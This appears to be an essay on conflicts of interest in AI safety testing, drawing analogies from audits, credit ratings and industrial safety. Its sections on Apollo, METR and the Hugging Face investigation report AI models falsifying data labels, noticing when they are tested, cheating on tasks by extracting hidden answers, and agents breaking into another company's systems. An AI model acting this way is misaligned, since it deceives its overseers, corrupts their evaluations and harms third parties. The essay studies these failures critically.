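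In a larger survey in 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. They gave less attention to what happens afterwards, for instance when people rely on a model for medical or financial advice. Companies may be studying what helps them finish a model and avoiding research that might embarrass them once it is on sale. That explanation fits the findings better than a simple one in which customers' complaints decide what gets studied.

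Both surveys covered only work the companies chose to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because few want to spend months on a paper the company may never release.

Some work that companies present as safety research mostly measures how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. The correlation for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was about 0.8. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score, and report progress on safety, just by training a bigger model. Tests of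 social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks followed capability much less closely.

The models in that study are long out of date, and newer safety tests have a different weakness, which is that models may recognize them as tests. Apollo found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater capability did not obviously explain the drop. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A vendor that cared only about pleasing its client could have reported the 0.17% rate and left out these caveats.

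### Evidence from biology and medicine

Universities have a longer record of what happens when researchers start to sell. In 2009 Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart published a study of 3,862 American life scientists, some of whom had taken out patents. Successful scientists are more likely to patent, so the authors gave extra weight to those who patented when their earlier careers suggested they wouldn't, or the reverse. After patenting, scientists published more papers, and the quality stayed the same or rose slightly. But their research appeared to shift towards questions of commercial interest. The authors measured this partly by whether paper titles used words common in the work of scientists who had already patented.

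The result is fairly encouraging about productivity, and it supports Hobbhahn's view that the direction of the work is what matters. But the result probably understates the pressure on a startup, because a professor whose patent earns nothing still has a salary, while a safety vendor without sales has to lay off staff.

Drug research shows how a sponsor can influence results without anyone doing careless work. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 studies of sponsorship. Trials paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of quality, such as proper randomisation, did not explain the gap. A company can run a trial well and still compare its drug with a weak alternative, or with too low a dose of a good one. Similarly, a safety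 vendor could honestly measure how often its monitor catches leaks but never test whether it catches deception.

In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked more directly at how research subjects are chosen, reviewing 36 studies of research on medicines, food and other industries. Companies tended to favour questions about things they could sell. In nutrition, that means more research on single nutrients that a manufacturer can add to a product, and less on diet as a whole. The nearest equivalent in AI safety may be a preference for filters and monitors over research on whether to build a system at all.

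### Grants distort research too

Defenders of selling reply that nonprofits also drift, but towards donors and prestigious conferences. Dave Orr, a commenter on *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, says that nonprofits easily end up doing things that "sound good to funders". Results are hard to measure and grants usually come once a year, so years can pass before anyone notices that a project is useless, whereas a company finds out as soon as customers refuse to buy. Depending on a few donors is also risky. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety in six months of 2022, then shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

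Transformer describes how this can narrow a field. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of advanced AI. Donors, grantees and company researchers often know each other socially or have worked together. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Critics of research on scheming have compared it with ape language studies from fifty years ago, when researchers hoped to find language and read too much into what they saw. If these critics are right, donors have spent a good deal of money on research that overinterpreted its results in ways that matched what the donors already feared.

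Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, accepts that donors distort research but thinks customers distort it far more. In a passage quoted in the same essay, she argues that customers "care about making their lives immediately better", while donors at least want what the researchers want, even if they misjudge how to get it. She recommends that founders try the nonprofit route first, because extra money doesn't help an organisation heading in the wrong direction.

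Woods seems right about work that mainly benefits people other than the customer, because a customer's refusal to pay for it isn't evidence of how valuable it is. Strong sales can also mislead, since a monitor may sell well because it saves engineers time rather than because it improves safety. But Orr's point is strong for tools. If a developer's safety team stops using a program for running tests, the program probably isn't much good, and its maker will learn that faster from a cancelled subscription than from a grant report.

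### How an outsider could notice drift

People inside a company are badly placed to notice it drifting away from safety. Hobbhahn worries about his own judgement, because nearly every choice of profit over safety comes with an argument that it will help safety later. For instance, selling capability environments would pay for more safety researchers, and monitoring ordinary mistakes would teach a company to monitor dangerous ones. Either argument might be true. He has also warned that a series of such decisions can put a company on a path it can't easily leave.

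Outsiders could ask a company to predict in advance, with a number, how much its commercial work will help make frontier AI safer. Apollo, for example, might predict how many deliberately hidden sabotage attempts a monitor tuned on customers' sessions will catch, and publish the result each year. If the monitor kept getting better at catching customers' everyday failures but no better at catching hidden sabotage, the product would be improving without making frontier AI safer.

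Contracts would be better evidence than mission statements of how selling affects a company's research. The most important term is whether a developer may train its models on the vendor's tests, because doing so turns a safety test into a training environment. The work a company has turned down is also evidence, so Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 counts somewhat in its favour.

A recent Apollo Research job advertisement listed four openings on the Watcher team and did not require a formal background in AI safety. This proves little about whether selling has changed the company's research agenda, because a growing product needs ordinary engineers and Apollo also promised more research on monitoring and control in the same advertisement. Several years of hiring only for the product would be more worrying, particularly if the company did not replace researchers who left.

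Outsiders would also learn something the company had good reason to keep quiet if a mission director resigned, or if donors stopped supporting the research because they no longer believed in it. They would learn less from a change of research topic, unless they also knew who had asked for it and who was paying.

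## Safety testers paid by the companies they test

A safety vendor can work on the right problems and still be tempted to soften its reports about a customer. An AI developer usually chooses who tests its model and often pays for the testing. It decides which version the tester sees, for how long and with which internal documents, and the contract may let it block the report. The tester knows these terms before starting work, and also knows that the developer can choose another tester for the next model if it dislikes the result.

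Suppose a testing company earns $500,000 a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report would lower the chance of keeping it from 90% to 60%, honesty costs the tester $600,000 on average. If being exposed for going easy on a client would cost it $5 million in lost business, a soft report is more profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 12%. Serious AI failures are rare, so a tester could overlook a real danger for years before anyone noticed. Testers can be biased without consciously making this calculation, because people who depend on a client find it hard to stay impartial even when they try.

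### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that different terms make testers more honest comes from factories in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to file a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chose and paid. An auditor could not work for the same plant more than three years running, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

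The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of them randomly placed under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

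Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

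Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the terms of the work mattered a great deal, regardless of the auditors' character.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge that figure, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the number of plants within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their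 water or power. Truthful audits would probably have done much less if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped as soon as accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change had some effect.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In 2012 John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between those dates as a natural experiment. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

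The consequences were much worse in the years before the financial crisis, when banks bundled debts into collateralised debt obligations and sold them in slices. Buyers relied on the agencies to say which slices were almost free of risk and deserved the top rating, AAA. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 of these products, also in 2012, and found that a leading agency had often approved a larger AAA slice than its own model allowed. The products that exceeded the model's limit by the most later suffered the worst downgrades. When Griffin and Tang corrected for all the agency's departures from its own standards, they found that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB, the lowest letter grade that still counts as investment grade.

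Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. Griffin and Tang, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team that rated them for clients. Issuers could also get opinions from several agencies and pay only for the rating they used, until a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general made agencies charge up front.

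### LMArena's private tests

AI developers have been able to do something similar with LMArena, the company that ranks models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a small group of preferred developers could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. They also entered their own models and found that submitting several could raise a developer's score even when the models were identical.

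Some of that gain is luck. If ten identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 models, it will be about 20 points too high. With errors of that size, a gain near 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences between the versions.

LMArena relied on this distinction in its reply. It said that its policy on private tests was public and open to any developer, and that developers give people a better product when they try several versions and release the one people prefer. It also disputed the simulation and argued that new votes after a release reduce a lead gained by luck. That is a fair answer as long as the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. When the version Meta released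 to the public was later added to the ranking, it entered at about 32nd.

LMArena's private tests probably began because a ranking needs developers to supply their models. Its owners can't be the reason, because Andreessen Horowitz announced its investment only in May 2025, after the dispute. But investment has since made the conflict of interest worse. Lightspeed, which led Anthropic's funding round of March 2025, also invested in LMArena. Later that year LMArena began selling evaluations to developers, so it now earns money from companies whose products it ranks.

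### FrontierMath

OpenAI owned FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that it commissioned from Epoch AI and that its own models were tested on. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch needed permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for the work, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a record score on the same problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

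Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, said in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. A verbal promise is hard to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

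In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. The two tests used different model versions, amounts of computing power and sets of problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But Epoch did publish a result that OpenAI, its funder, probably did not welcome.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists later paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Before accepting a job, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and it now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access. It keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small stake in the industry's success.

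### How outside testers of frontier models work

METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Donors can evidently support this approach on a large scale, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. However, METR still needs developers to give it access.

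*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had carried out under better terms. OpenAI let it test the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve the report, but METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

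The result of the same evaluation depended heavily on the tester's judgement. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published both numbers and said that neither was reliable. A tester anxious to please a client could have published only the more convenient number without saying anything false.

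METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, but until a company agreed to the release of its information, it could leave the project silently. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It was slow to challenge redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

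METR has publicly criticized a developer it depends on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its opinion that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. Anthropic still gave METR early access to Claude Opus 5.5, and METR published reviews of two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn. A developer has some reason to keep working with a critic if it wants outsiders to believe what it says, though that reason may weaken if the criticism ever threatens a major release.

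A developer can also limit what outside investigators examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. In an account published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that training had reinforced cheating. Outsiders therefore could not independently check how training had led to the behaviour, which was the information most useful for preventing a repeat.

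Other testers do charge developers, as Alice does. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies market rates so that donors don't subsidise them. It limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total, and has refused contracts that restricted its right to publish non-confidential findings. But confidentiality agreements often stop it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. The 10% limit protects its independence well, but a startup that depends on sales to developers could not adopt it.

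### AVERI's proposals

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) described its founding idea as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out AVERI's plan the same month. It proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough investigation.

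A level 1 audit lasts weeks or a few months, relies heavily on what the company provides, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At level 2, auditors gather direct evidence over several months and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. A level 2 audit could expose cherry-picked results and might cost $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception and would require continuous access costing several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 audits for all frontier AI and level 2 audits soon for the leading developers, but accept that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

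The plan's rules on independence address most of the steps in the conflict of interest. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should not depend on one client or sell consulting to companies they audit. Payment should not depend on the findings. Standard contracts should make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor, and if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Some of the plan's contributors work for organisations that could sell such audits, including Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, though several of the rules would make the work less profitable.

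The plan does not recommend one model for who should pay, citing too little evidence, but it calls for particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators. Brundage later suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models.

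In August 2026 AVERI tried a technical solution to the problem FrontierMath had exposed. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside encrypted hardware that hid the model's weights from AVERI and the questions from Google, so Google could not have trained on them. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's own services verified the hardware and AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code. AVERI gave Google its results privately, and nobody published a safety score.

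### What the remedies would do to a testing business

| Remedy | Effect on the conflict | Effect on a testing startup |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The developer stops paying its tester directly | Steadier income, at a price the pool sets |
| Random assignment | The developer cannot choose or drop a tester | Lower sales costs, but no extra work for a better reputation |
| Government testing | The tester does not need the developer's money | Fewer private customers, perhaps some state contracts |
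| Back-checks | A soft report is more likely to come to light | Higher costs, and new work checking competitors |
| Publication rights | The developer cannot bury a bad result | Lost clients, unless every tester has the same rights |
| Liability for false certificates | Exposure costs the tester more | Expensive insurance, which favours large firms |

Pooling would be cheap for the industry. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 would raise about $8 million, enough for up to eight audits at level 2. But a pool doesn't help much if the companies being tested control it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, already manages a fund that gives grants to testers. A tester who wants another grant may still prefer not to upset the Forum's members.

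Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, which was worth $600,000 in the opening example. It worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of firms could take the same readings. Only a few organisations can test whether an AI model is deceptive or would help with biological weapons, so a similar scheme for AI would have to assign testers within each speciality, and some specialities might have just one or two. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will let developers choose their auditors.

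Government testers avoid commercial pressure but face other kinds. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. A minister could cut that budget, and the institute still relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Governments can also pay outside testers, as the European AI Office does with METR.

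In the opening example, honesty becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of a repeat test that reliably exposes leniency reaches 12%, so a 20% chance would be more than enough, even if the developer still chose its tester. Back-checks are less reliable at catching bad tests than at catching dishonest testers, because two AI testers may share the same blind spot. In Gujarat the colleges could measure the smoke again, but a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could fool both the original tester and the checker.

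Publication rights work best when all testers have them. A startup that insists on them when its competitors don't will lose business, whereas a legal right to publish would protect it and let it build a public record for future customers to judge. Developers would still need to remove trade secrets and instructions for attacks, so someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a redaction was justified.

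Liability can't deter a tester beyond what it has to lose, which is the judgment-proof problem again. If exposure would cost the tester in the example $10 million instead of $5 million, a soft report would stop paying once the chance of exposure passed 6%. But for a startup with only $2 million to lose, the chance would have to pass 30%. Compulsory insurance could help, as long as the insurer could judge the quality of the tests. Testers might also respond to liability by making their conclusions too vague to prove false.

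The package closest to the Gujarat experiment would combine a pool, random assignment, a fixed fee and back-checks. It could give a testing startup a steady income and a modest profit without the need to please developers. But the startup could not raise its prices or win more of the market by pleasing them, so it would probably never grow large enough to satisfy a venture fund. Investors in testing companies therefore have a financial reason to prefer that developers keep choosing their own testers.

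## Whether financial pressure makes other industries less safe

An AI developer that is short of money or anxious to please its shareholders might also cut its own safety work, and outside testers would see only part of the result. Nobody has measured how AI companies' finances affect their safety. Researchers have measured the effect of finances on safety in industries where regulators count accidents, injuries and deaths, and the results vary a good deal by industry.

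### Airlines

Passengers can't judge how well an airline maintains its planes, so an airline short of cash can save on maintenance or training without losing customers straight away. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality in commercial aviation, but finds that airlines rarely compete on it openly.

In 1986 the economist Devra Golbe looked for a link between US airlines' profits and their accidents, and found little evidence of one. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, argues that Golbe had too little data to detect a link. Accidents are rare, and Golbe's figures covered only a few years of the main carriers' domestic flights.

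Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales), so that the cost of an accident could not distort the profit figure. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, foreign routes and general improvements over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

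That estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. But Rose's estimate was larger and more precise when she compared each airline with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that good managers make some airlines both more profitable and safer. The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, watched them more closely.

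Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University reached a different result in 2013, using data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. Each 10% by which it missed or beat the target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. His 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, so they are a better measure of general care than of the risk of disaster. He found the same pattern in 5,829 lesser incidents.

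The two studies disagree most about an airline whose profits have just collapsed. Rose's results suggest that it becomes more dangerous, and Madsen's that it becomes safer. This is partly because Rose's model assumes accidents fall steadily as profits rise, while Madsen's allows a peak in the middle. The studies also measure different things, so an airline that has earned thin profits for years is weak by Rose's measure but may be exactly on target by Madsen's. Both could be right if people take risks both when money is short and when a profit target is just within reach. Rose had no direct data on safety spending, so she could not show which savings caused the accidents.

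### Nuclear reactors

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the commercial reactors in the United States and could charge prices that covered their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to rely on market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. The sold reactors went on to have fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although critics had expected the new owners to neglect safety.

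Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them revenue. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses nearly all the income from a day out of service and saves very little. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, a month's shutdown would cost its owner almost $29 million in sales, which would pay for a lot of maintenance. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose. Output rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales, so the new owners did not get their better record by running the reactors less.

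The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply in 2019. Neither side found that competition had made safety worse.

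Hausman cautions that the result depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise the owner could keep selling electricity while ignoring the danger. An owner who already plans to close a plant has few future sales to protect and might skip repairs. Nobody can measure whether the chance of a meltdown changed, so Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophic one.

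### Injuries at work

Debt seems to make workplaces more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used US government injury records from 2002 to 2009, with 43,721 yearly reports from workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22% of the value of its assets, a typical variation, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept people off work were 6.5% higher.

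Companies in debt differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt companies that happened to have large debts falling due. Throughout the period, changes in the oil price raised or lowered the amount oil producers could spend on their other businesses. In each case injuries fell where companies had more cash, or rose where they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a typical increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8% to 12%.

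Each test has a weakness. The companies most exposed to the financial crisis already had a different trend in injuries, and the oil test covered workplaces from only 19 exposed companies. Similar results from three unrelated events are more convincing than a result from any one of them, but Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim to have proved that a lack of cash causes injuries.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value fell with each additional injury, by a rough estimate of $99,000. If that is right, companies short of cash were cutting safety spending that would have paid for itself. Such spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. The researchers cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

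A profitable company can come under pressure from the stock market instead. eBay's shares, for example, fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 missed analysts' forecast by one cent a share. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found about 12% more injuries at companies that met the forecast or just beat it than at other companies (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the study covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011 and defined just beating the forecast as beating it by no more than two cents a share. In a typical workplace at companies that met or just beat the forecast, one employee in 24 suffered a recorded injury, compared with one in 27 at other companies.

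Caskey and Ozel think managers were making staff work faster or longer and spending less on training and supervision. They had to infer this from output and general spending, because companies don't report safety spending separately. A rush of orders could also have caused both the injuries and the narrow success in meeting the forecast. But the link between the two was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where the company relied on government contracts that it could lose over a poor safety record. Managers responding to the cost of injuries would produce that pattern, but a rush of orders would not obviously do so.

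High demand can also make an industry less safe, even though it brings in more money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* studied US metal mines and found that injuries and safety violations rose substantially when world metal prices went up. Higher prices gave the mines more money to spend on safety, but they also meant that mines lost more revenue when they stopped digging. When a mine received extra cash without a higher price for its metal, injuries fell.

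### Nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened to patients when such firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients, who were often recovering after hospital treatment.

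A simple comparison before and after the purchases showed about 2% more deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the fact that people who live closest to a home owned by private equity are more likely to go there, whatever their health. On this basis, they found that going to such a home raised the death rate by 11%, or very roughly one or two extra deaths for every hundred patients. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase, which implied 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years.

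After the purchases, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% less time with each patient. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. But the homes also added registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients. Some patients may have benefited. The private equity firms chose which homes to buy, so the effects might be different at other homes.

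Private equity ownership does not always reduce safety. UCLA Anderson Review describes research from 2020 which found that workplaces became safer in the two years after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, and their new owners had reason to expect that future buyers would check the injury record. Families choosing a nursing home have much less information than those buyers, and the average home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, so poor care may cost it little. Gupta and colleagues cite other research which found that private equity owners increased nursing time in homes that faced strong competition and reduced it in the rest.

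### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft that used much less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering a completely new plane, but decided instead to fit larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, and called the result the 737 MAX.

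The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some extreme situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors on the outside of the plane. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the two crashes that followed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought it until the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

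The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about it. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX after a short computer course, since simulator training is expensive and takes pilots off work. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, whose first order was for 150 planes, a discount of $1 million on each plane if the FAA required simulator training. The more Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, a powerful new system, the more likely the FAA was to require that training.

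Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 Max. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff certify parts of a design on its behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes this practice as nearly universal in manufacturing. The FAA has too few specialists to examine every part. But those employees depended on Boeing for their careers, and House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own experts. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had followed the rules, which the investigators took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

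Some critics reject the idea that Boeing rushed. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* points out that the MAX took five years to develop, longer than the 777, an entirely new design. This is a good objection to the claim that Boeing had too little time, but it answers concerns about cost less well, because the promise to Southwest penalised simulator training however long development took.

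Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, part of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Boeing could have avoided most of these costs with a second sensor, a less powerful flight-control system or better training, all of which would have cost far less.

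Yet the potential loss did not deter Boeing, probably in part because its decision-makers thought a disaster extremely unlikely. Avoiding the discount to Southwest was by itself worth $150 million. Risking an $18 billion loss to save that much looks worthwhile to anyone who puts the chance of disaster below about 0.8%. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and respond within seconds, so they would have put the chance much lower than that. The investigators also found that the chief engineer of the MAX programme had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He and the programme's general manager had both left the programme for other jobs by the time of the first crash.

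Boeing and the FAA had warnings before the second crash. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew which switches to use. After landing, the captain reported several warning messages but did not mention using the switches, so the next crew never learned of it. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

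Boeing also had plenty of money, earning more than $10 billion in 2018. It looks more like Madsen's airlines near their targets, or the companies trying to meet analysts' forecasts, than like Rose's struggling small carriers. It could have paid for a safer design, but it was trying to catch up with competitors and keep promises it had made.

### How AI compares

Competition did the least harm where a failure stopped the product from earning money. A reactor that shuts down sells no electricity, and an AI service that crashes or deletes files will soon lose customers. But a model that deceives its users without being caught would keep selling, much as a nursing home can fill its beds while giving poor care. AI customers are often companies with technical staff, who can judge a product better than a sick patient can judge their care. Even so, their checks may miss problems, because some AI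 models behave better when they recognise a test, whereas a patient's bedsores are still there when an inspector arrives.

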